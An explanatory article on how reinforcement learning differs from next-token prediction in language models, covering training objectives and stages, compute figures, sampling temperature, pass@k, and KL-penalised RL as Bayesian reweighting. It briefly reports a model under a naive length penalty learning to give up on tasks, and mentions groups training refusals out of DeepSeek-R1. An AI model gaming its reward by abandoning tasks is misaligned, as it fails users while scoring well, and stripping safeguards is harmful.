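# How reinforcement learning changes language models trained on next-token prediction, and what sampling temperature controls

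## How language models are trained and how their text is sampled

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a document or conversation and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A program can use those probabilities to generate text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and so do agents that write software or search the web for users.

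Developers train language models in two ways. In next-token prediction, the older method, training raises the probability the model gives to whatever comes next in existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, each response gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers agree that RL changes how a model behaves, but disagree about what sort of change it is. Some hold that the model is still a next-token predictor afterwards. Others hold that RL mostly reweights responses the model could already write, or that it turns the model into a policy (a rule for choosing actions) aimed at outcomes. Much of this disagreement depends on what the two kinds of training optimise and on how the model's probabilities become the text a user reads.

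### From text to probabilities and back

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. The vocabulary is a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. If $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ is the text so far, the model is a function

$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

that returns one probability for every token in the vocabulary, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

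To compute these probabilities, the network first gives each token a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, uses the example of a toy customer-service agent with four candidate tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. The softmax converts their raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 into probabilities of about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02.

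To write anything longer than a token, a program runs a loop. The model scores the candidates, the program picks one, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. The model never chooses among whole sentences, and it could hardly do so by listing them: with a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of just twenty tokens. It does, however, imply a probability for each of them. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

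$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This identity connects the two kinds of training. RL scores whole responses, but it can only adjust a function that outputs probabilities for single tokens.

### The two objectives

Next-token prediction takes a fixed body of text and looks for weights that make the following sum as large as possible:

$$J_{\text{next}}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

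The training objective is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next in the text. Maximizing this sum is called maximum likelihood estimation. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the objective with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the model reads the first three words and is scored on the probability it gave to the fourth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave "really" a probability of 0.02, "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.01. The negative natural logarithms are 3.91, 1.39 and 4.61, and their average, 3.30, is the cross-entropy loss, which training is designed to lower. Raising $e$ to that average gives the perplexity, here about 27, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 27 equally likely tokens.

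A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token that the model expected takes few bits to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats prediction and compression as equivalent and places this process at the root of modern AI. He says other methods mostly harness the intelligence it produces. The loss that laboratories track this way describes the model before RL. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's own loss curve does not depend on the RL stage, so a falling curve is no evidence about what RL adds.

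The RL objective looks different:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is a collection of prompts or tasks, $y$ is a rollout (one complete response or task attempt generated by the model), and $R$ is the reward, the score the rollout receives. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many draws. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that answers an arithmetic problem correctly in 30% of its attempts has an objective of 0.3 for that problem. The goal of training is to raise it towards 1.

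Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the more general form that the field inherited from robotics and game playing. An agent passes through a series of states, takes an action in each, and collects rewards, and later rewards may count for less. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Many implementations simplify further by treating the entire response as one action, as the formula above does.

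In next-token prediction, the training text is given, and the model $p_\theta$ only assigns probabilities to it. In RL, the model also generates the text, so its training data changes as its weights change, and a response it never generates is never rewarded. Next-token prediction scores the model token by token on how well it predicts what a person wrote, including mistakes. RL scores whatever the reward measures, often with a single number for thousands of tokens. If the reward measures correctness, a correct proof receives the full reward even if no person would have worded it that way.

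Developers choose what the reward measures, and they can choose badly. Reflection AI, an American company, penalized its model Beam for every unnecessary token in the hope of getting shorter answers. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a model under a naive version of that penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up uses the fewest tokens. Reflection addressed this with a very large amount of RL, enough for the model to learn to solve tasks briefly.

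Most working systems also use a policy-gradient algorithm to turn the scores into weight updates. They often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model's probabilities.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues documents well, but it may answer a question with a list of more questions, because that is sometimes what follows a question on the web.

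Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example responses, which developers collect from people or other models. After SFT, the model answers in the manner of the examples. Like the earlier training, SFT teaches the model to imitate given text.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response in each pair a higher score. The language model then generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm uses the score to adjust the language model's weights. This process repeats many times. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches a reference answer or a program passes its unit tests.

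InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in March 2022, set the pattern for RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes its three steps as canonical: SFT on human demonstrations, training a reward model on human comparisons, and then RL against that reward model using the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. The RL step was small by today's standards.

In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, made RL central to training. Its developers first ran RL directly on a base model, without SFT, to produce R1-Zero, which they used to seed reasoning behaviour for the full run. R1 went through four stages: SFT on written-out reasoning, RL on reasoning tasks, another round of SFT on the model's own better responses, and a final round of RL. R1-Zero matters to the dispute over what RL does because it had no other training after pre-training,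 so any ability it had that its base model lacked came from RL.

Experiments of that kind have since become harder to interpret because developers now add a phase called mid-training between pre-training and RL. In this phase, the model trains on high-quality text mixed with worked reasoning. Mid-training overlaps heavily with SFT, and Lambert calls it crucial to making RL work at scale. Lambert also doubts that a true base model, one with almost no ability to write out a chain of thought, still exists. So when a recent study compares a model before and after RL, the model has usually trained on the style of reasoning that RL rewards before RL starts.

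Training recipes have kept adding stages. NVIDIA lists continued pre-training, SFT and then RL across many environments as successive stages for its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model, and the continued pre-training includes training to predict several future tokens at once. In 2026 several developers also began to train separate specialists, each with its own SFT and RL, and merge them into one final model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces this method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. In the merging step, called on-policy distillation, the final model generates its own text, as in RL, but the training signal comes from the specialists' next-token probabilities.

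### How much reinforcement learning models now receive

For DeepSeek-R1, RL was still a minor expense. The public figures that Lambert has put together, counted in hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs), show how quickly that changed:

| Model | Pre-training, million GPU-hours | RL, million GPU-hours | RL relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
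| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | more than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 4 times |

The last row is partly an estimate, because Thinking Machines Lab, the maker of Inkling, published how long pre-training took but not how many processors it used. GPU-hours also somewhat overstate RL's share of the computation, because an RL run spends much of its time generating text, which uses the processors less fully.

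Beam illustrates the scale of such a run. Marshall reports that Reflection ran more than 100 million rollouts on 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, or about forty finished attempts per second. Including evaluations and experiments, the company started about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which a model tries things out.

Rollouts have also become long. Microsoft AI measured a million of them from one day of a production run, and Lambert reproduces the medians: two minutes and one turn (an exchange between the model and its tools) for an instruction-following task, seven minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. Lambert estimates that the longer rollouts probably run to millions of tokens. When the reward comes only at the end, a single score applies to all the tokens in a rollout.

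An RL environment consists of a task, a place to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. Some are a mathematics problem and its answer. Others are working copies of real software. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, specialised companies rebuild sites like DoorDash at about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train its agents. Barber and Denain, in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments within a year. By December 2026 Lambert puts the number of environments in a large training run at around a million. Many of these have no exact check, so another language model grades the attempts, which makes the distinction between RLHF and RLVR less clear.

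The shift looks even larger across whole companies. Lambert also shows the same research firm's estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which pre-training falls from 67% of computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while RL and the rest of post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for recent quarters are outside estimates, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they show the same direction of change as the runs with public figures. Describing RL as a small final adjustment to a pre-trained model fits the systems of 2022 much better than those of today.

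### Temperature and other sampling settings

Once training is over, the weights stay fixed, and someone still has to decide how to turn probabilities into text. Temperature is the best-known setting. The program divides every raw score $z_i$ by a number $T$ before it applies the softmax:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. The same operation has a second form that is easier to compute by hand, in which each ordinary probability $p_i$ goes to the power $1/T$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

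$$p_T(i) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a text begins "The weather today is", and the model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.60, "cloudy" 0.30 and "cold" 0.10. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.46, to get 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2 the exponent is one half, so the program takes square roots.

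| Temperature | "sunny" | "cloudy" | "cold" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 |

"Sunny" stays first and "cold" stays last in every row, as they would at any positive temperature, because raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order. Temperature changes the ratios between them. "Sunny" is twice as likely as "cloudy" at temperature 1, four times as likely at 0.5, and about 1.4 times as likely at 2.

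The last column gives the entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for three tokens is about 1.10. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives an effective number of options, as with perplexity. This number is about 1.8 at temperature 0.5, 2.5 at temperature 1 and 2.8 at temperature 2.

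As the temperature approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the most probable token. At exactly zero, the formula would require division by zero, so software that accepts the setting usually switches to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and involves no randomness. If two tokens tie for the highest probability, a typical program picks the one that comes earlier in its list.

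Two other common settings cut off the tail of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets all others to zero and rescales the rest. With $k = 2$, the weather example becomes 0.67 for "sunny" and 0.33 for "cloudy". Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total reaches $p$. With $p = 0.75$, it keeps "sunny" and "cloudy" and drops "cold", because "sunny" alone reaches only 0.60. Top-p keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few of them, while top-k always keeps the same number.

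The settings interact. In Hydari and Iqbal's scheme, temperature acts first and the cut comes afterwards. At temperature 0.5, "sunny" already has a probability of 0.78, so top-p with $p = 0.75$ leaves only that token to draw. Unlike a cut, which makes some tokens impossible, any positive temperature leaves every token with some chance.

### Weights, distribution and draw

Given the same weights, text and numerical conditions, a language model computes the same probabilities each time, although busy servers do not always hold the numerical conditions fixed. Chance enters only when a program draws a token from those probabilities, and even then it usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. For this reason, Hydari and Iqbal consider it imprecise to call a language model random, as people often do.

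To draw a token, the program lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. At temperature 1, "sunny" covers 0 to 0.60 and "cloudy" covers 0.60 to 0.90, so the number 0.72 yields "cloudy". At temperature 0.5, "sunny" covers 0 to 0.78, so the same number yields "sunny", even though the model's weights are unchanged.

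An unexpected word in a model's output can have three separate causes. Training may have changed the weights. The distribution may have changed because the preceding text was different or because someone altered a sampling setting. Or the weights and distribution may be the same, and the random draw picked a different token. A single draw can have large effects because every later probability depends on the chosen token, and in an agent that token may determine which tool the system calls next.

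RL and a change in temperature can produce the same probabilities. Training could change the weights so that the model gave 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 1, and that distribution alone would not show whether it came from the trained model or the old model at temperature 0.5. The difference can appear across many texts, because temperature applies the same rule everywhere and never makes "cloudy" more likely than "sunny", while training can reverse that order after one text and leave the probabilities after another unchanged. How much RL actually changes the probabilities in these ways is an empirical question.

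In ordinary use, sampling affects one conversation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. During RL, it also affects the weights, because the training algorithm updates them using the reward scores of the sampled rollouts. An unlikely token that happens to be sampled and leads to a success can become likely afterward.

### Counting solutions with pass@k

Because a model's answers vary from draw to draw, a single attempt says little about what the model is able to do. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ sampled attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

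$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

and pass@k is the average of this over all problems. For $q = 0.1$ the chance is 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten, and practically 100% with a hundred.

Suppose two imaginary models take a test of ten problems. The first solves each of five problems in 80% of its attempts and never solves the other five. The second solves each of the ten problems in 10% of its attempts.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
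|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Second model | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |

The first model is the better choice for getting a right answer on the first attempt, but the second has wider coverage, which is the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts. Pass@1 mostly reflects how reliably a model finds correct solutions, while pass@k at large $k$ reflects whether it can find one at all. If RL only made existing solutions more frequent, it would raise pass@1 but leave pass@k at large $k$ unchanged, or even lower it.

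In practice researchers do not know $q$. They draw some larger number of attempts $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ from those $n$ contains at least one success:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers in ten attempts, the estimate for pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. This figure applies only when something, such as a unit test or an answer key, can recognise the correct attempt among the five. Without such a check, a user would have to choose one of the attempts. Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. Under greedy decoding, all $k$ attempts are normally identical, so pass@k equals pass@1 for any $k$.

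## The view that they are still next-token predictors

RL changes a model's weights, but the network keeps the same layers and still produces text one token at a time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) can therefore define a language model as a machine that predicts the next token. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, calls this "an engineering fact". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quotes the passage and disputes it. Shanahan finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen, and he does not mean the description as a criticism.

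The view extends to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) defines a chain of thought as intermediate tokens that the model generates in the usual way, and treats reasoning and answer as a single output. The programmer who blogs as antirez criticizes researchers who once dismissed language models and now say that chain of thought turned the models into something else. The architecture and the next-token target are the same, antirez writes, and the model still produces the chain token by token. In the same post, antirez rejects the idea that these models are parrots, and credits RL with teaching them to produce tokens that converge on a useful reply.

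Some behavioural evidence also supports the view. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text and only 47% when it was highly improbable. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable, on this task and three others, such as reversing a list of words. This is what one would expect if tendencies learned in next-token training persist after RL. It is weaker evidence that the models are only next-token predictors, since a person decoding by hand would also do better with a plausible sentence, and developers have greatly increased RL since o1.

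### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of this view. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to what they mean. The paper argues from linguistics that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model trained only on the forms has no access to the meanings. In this account, readers find the output coherent because people habitually infer a speaker's beliefs and intentions from text, even when there is no speaker.

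Bender (2026) maintained that position in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, arguing that language models are trained on string prediction and receive only form as input. *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026), an essay by a critic of AI in schools, defends the label while granting that the models are useful to many millions of people. It argues that "stochastic" fits because each reply is a probabilistic guess at what text should follow, and that "parrot" fits because there is no one in the servers who means what the text says. A footnote concedes that newer training methods have improved the models in unexpected ways but maintains that the basic process is still language in and language out.

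That footnote only briefly covers Bender's premise about what the model learns from, which is the part of the argument that RL affects most. A unit test provides more than text. *polly wants a better argument*, a reply to the parrot view, cites a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, which grants that a learner has "partial grounding" if its data pairs code with tests of what the code does. RL on unit tests, theorem provers and similar checks supplies that pairing on a large scale, so by this criterion the models trained this way are partly grounded. The grounding is still only partial because a pass or a fail is a narrow link to the world, and the reply doesn't show that a model has intentions to communicate.

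Calling a language model a parrot is also different from calling it a next-token predictor, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out. A mechanism that predicts words might use their meanings to do it, and real parrots copy sounds without predicting anything. Someone can therefore deny that language models are parrots and still hold that they are next-token predictors, as antirez does.

### What the chain rule implies

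A model's next-token probabilities multiply together to give the probability of a whole response. The chain rule of probability says that the reverse also works. Take any distribution $P$ over texts, whatever produced them, and it equals

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, regardless of how the texts were produced. Suppose a writer produces two-word weather notes and always chooses the last word first. The writer flips a fair coin to choose "rain" or "snow", then puts "heavy" in front of "rain" 90% of the time and in front of "snow" 30% of the time, and otherwise writes "light". A next-token machine can produce the same notes with the same frequencies from left to right. It gives "heavy" a probability of 0.60 as the first word, then gives "rain" a probability of 0.75 after "heavy"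 and 0.125 after "light".

| Note | Writer, last word first | Machine, first word first |
|---|---|---|
| heavy rain | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| light rain | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.05 |
| heavy snow | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| light snow | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.35 |

Nobody could tell which of the two had written the notes, however many they read. The probability of 0.60 for "heavy" is the sum of 0.45 and 0.15, one term for each possible ending, so the correct probability for the first word already depends on what may come after it.

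*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that generating a document by repeated next-token prediction is statistically equivalent to generating it whole. It also proves that if some test can distinguish a model's next $k$ tokens from real text, then there is a way to lower the model's next-token loss. Training on single tokens therefore also rewards getting longer stretches right.

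A model's output format therefore does not indicate how far ahead the model looks or what its developers trained it for. *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes a policy trained to maximize expected reward as a product of next-token probabilities. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, notes that next-token prediction can implement a policy over actions when a program executes the model's output as tool calls and feeds back the results. One such system, GeneGPT, lets a language model query genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

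The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist for any way of writing, but not that a network of a given size can compute them or that training will find them. Whether actual models work out later words in advance is an empirical question, and researchers have looked inside models to answer it.

### Two meanings of "prediction"

A weather forecast is a prediction because tomorrow's weather will show whether it was right. Next-token prediction in pre-training is prediction in the same sense, because the text already has a next token, which the model's probabilities can match well or badly. In RL there is no such token, only a reward for what the model wrote.

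*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) presents the training loops for next-token prediction and reinforcement learning (RL) as short programs. Both contain the same step, which makes a token more likely after the tokens before it, and only the reason for the step differs. So antirez is right that the model's output has the same form throughout, but the "next-token target" is the same only in form, because no existing text supplies it during RL.

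McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One has learned from grandmaster games and outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other has explored every possible game and picks the move with the best chance of winning. Both output one move at a time, but it would be odd to call the second a next-move predictor. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of RL, because a language model explores only the responses it samples and starts RL resembling the first program. It may therefore end up anywhere between the two.

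RL changes what a model's token probabilities mean. When a base model gives a token a probability of 0.7, it is estimating how often that token follows such text, and anyone with enough text can check the estimate. After RL, 0.7 is only how often the model will write the token. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with 30%. A good predictor gives them in those proportions and is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A model that always gives the first answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward is for correctness, RL therefore favours always giving the first answer, as if it were certain.

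Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, used another language model to group answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them for it. Their explanation is that a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could lower its next-token loss by being less confident, so pre-training tends to remove the gap. The versions trained with RL to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, but neither were base models that wrote out a chain of thought, so poor calibration alone does not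 prove that a model was trained with RL.

A more direct test is to give the models text and measure how well they predict it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, did this with Llama 2 and OLMo, two open model families, on nine collections of text. After RLHF the models had higher perplexity than their base models, meaning they predicted the text less well, even when it consisted of conversations with chat assistants. Training both versions further on the same text did not close the gap. The RLHF models did better on text they had written themselves, giving their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. These models are now old, and the comparison includes the effects of SFT as well as RL, but it is a quite literal test of whether RLHF models are still next-token predictors. They can still do the task they were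 first trained on, but less well than their base models.

### Piper and Alexander

Kelsey Piper accepts that there is some truth in calling language models next-token predictors, but objects to what readers take from it. Piper's essay in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), responds to an article in The Atlantic that described language models as making statistically informed guesses about the next word. Piper calls this description "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely false as worded but leave well-informed readers with a false picture.

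Piper installed GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, to show what a pure predictor does. Given the prompt "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the text with an invented account of a politician's career. When Piper added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued that text too instead of following the instruction. Today's chatbots answer the question because of their later training, and they will also write improbable text on request. Piper therefore sees next-token prediction as an ability that these models have, and can even use to avoid likely text, rather than as what they are.

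The example of improbable text is weaker evidence than it seems. When a user asks for strange words, they become the probable continuation, and a good enough base model would supply them too. GPT-2 is also a very weak model, as Piper says, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of later training from the effect of size. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested could answer trivia questions. Piper's boldest claim is that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the work done after pre-training. OpenAI's Pachocki holds nearly the opposite view, that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that prediction produces.

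Some of Piper's readers objected that the later training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. Scott Alexander addressed their objection in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He argued that calling a model a next-token predictor confuses the task that shaped it with what goes on inside it, which would be true even without the later training. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and according to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain learns during a person's lifetime largely by predicting its next sensations. But a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about any of these things.

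Alexander's example of what happens inside a model is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks. Claude has to track how far along the line it is. It represents this position as a point on a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by, in effect, rotating the curve. Predicting a line break is literally next-token prediction, and Claude does it with a geometrical calculation that nobody designed.

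The argument shows that a model trained to predict text does not necessarily just shuffle word statistics. It does not establish that a model's inner workings resemble a person's, a claim for which Alexander relies on an analogy with the brain. The argument also applies to RL, because if the training task does not reveal what goes on inside a model, then training a model for reward does not show that it wants reward.

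### Is reinforcement learning a thin layer?

One reader replying to Piper's essay objects that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of their predictions, and that almost all the information they hold is in the base model.

SFT and RLHF change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, as Lin stresses, so they are not literally a layer that can be removed to leave the base model untouched. DeepSeek-R1 is an example. Its official app has filters that interrupt answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Running the model elsewhere avoids those filters, but the refusals built into the weights remain. Independent groups removed many of these refusals with further training and kept the model's reasoning ability. Some trained behaviors can therefore be removed fairly easily, but the RLHF models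 that Li and colleagues retrained did not regain their base models' skill at prediction.

Some developers now use more computing for RL than for pre-training, so the layer is no longer thin in that sense, though it could still be thin in the sense that RL teaches little. The reader's point about information is stronger. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so if each of the 100 million rollouts behind Reflection's Beam had such a score, the rewards would total at most 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. Pre-training text runs to trillions of tokens. But a small amount of information can change behaviour a great deal. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Lin mentions, used no human games and learned by playing against itself, where each game ends in a win or a loss.

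Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone knew exactly how the models worked, because people could still differ over whether to say "predict" when there is no true next token, and over what a model really is. Grzankowski and colleagues liken language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers redesigned it for play, because developers go on to optimise the models for answering questions and giving advice. They contrast this with WD-40, which people use as a lubricant although its makers developed it to displace water. The growth of RL since 2024 strengthens the comparison with Play-Doh, but only for those who accept that a thing's function depends on what its makers optimised it for.

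Other parts of the question are factual. One is how well a model predicts other people's text, and measurements show that models do this less well after RLHF. Another is how much of a reasoning model's ability its starting model already had, which researchers can investigate by letting the starting model attempt the same problems many times.

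## The view that reinforcement learning reweights what the model already writes

Before RL begins, a model gives some probability to an enormous number of responses, good and bad. According to the reweighting view, RL makes the rewarded responses more likely and the rest less likely, without adding new ones. The RL objective with a KL penalty gives this view an exact mathematical form.

### The objective and its optimum

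Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Take a single prompt, and let $p_0(y)$ be the probability the starting model gives to response $y$ and $p(y)$ the probability the model in training gives it. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The RL objective subtracts it from the expected reward:

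$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives the usual reasons for this penalty, which is meant to keep the model's language from drifting, stop the model from over-optimising a flawed reward, and protect what it learned earlier.

A few lines of algebra give the best possible policy. First, put both terms under one sum:

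$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]$$

Since $R(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators do not add up to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

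The objective then becomes

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

Training cannot change the first term, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the objective is highest when $p = p^*$. The ideal result of RL is therefore the starting model with every response's probability multiplied by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, of which A is wrong and B and C are correct. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each correct response has a multiplier of $e^2$, or about 7.39.

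| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Multiplier | Product | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The chance of a correct response rises from 30% to 76%, and the penalty keeps it from rising further. A policy that always wrote B would get a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.69 for its distance from the starting model. Its score of 0.31 would be hardly better than the starting model's 0.30, while the optimum scores 0.54.

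B is five times as likely as C both before and after training, because their rewards are equal and so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, by contrast, squares the probabilities of a list of tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. Doing the same to these three responses would make B 25 times as likely as C and raise the wrong answer A from 0.70 to 0.88. Reweighting leaves a response that starts with a probability of exactly zero at zero, whatever its reward.

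### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the starting model as the prior, $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of a correct response are 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43. The evidence multiplies them by 7.39 to give posterior odds of 3.17, which correspond to the 76% probability in the table.

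Korbak and colleagues illustrate this with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum is exactly the starting model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Training the network amounts to variational inference, a standard technique that adjusts a distribution until it is as close as possible to a posterior that is too complicated to compute. They also call $\beta$ a temperature, but it differs from the sampling temperature because it scales the reward during training and is not used once the weights are fixed.

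If RL is only a way of approximating a posterior, other ways of approximating it should work too. The simplest is to sample from the starting model until it produces an acceptable response. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) developed a more efficient version for agents whose weights they could not change. They ran several attempts at a task in parallel, and at intervals a separately trained network estimated how much reward each attempt would go on to earn. The program tended to drop attempts with low estimates and copy those with high ones. On simulated shopping, science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting, this method outperformed prompting alone, and with enough computation it also outperformed baselines trained by RL. On those tasks, at least, choosing among actions that a fixed model already produced was enough to match RL's results.

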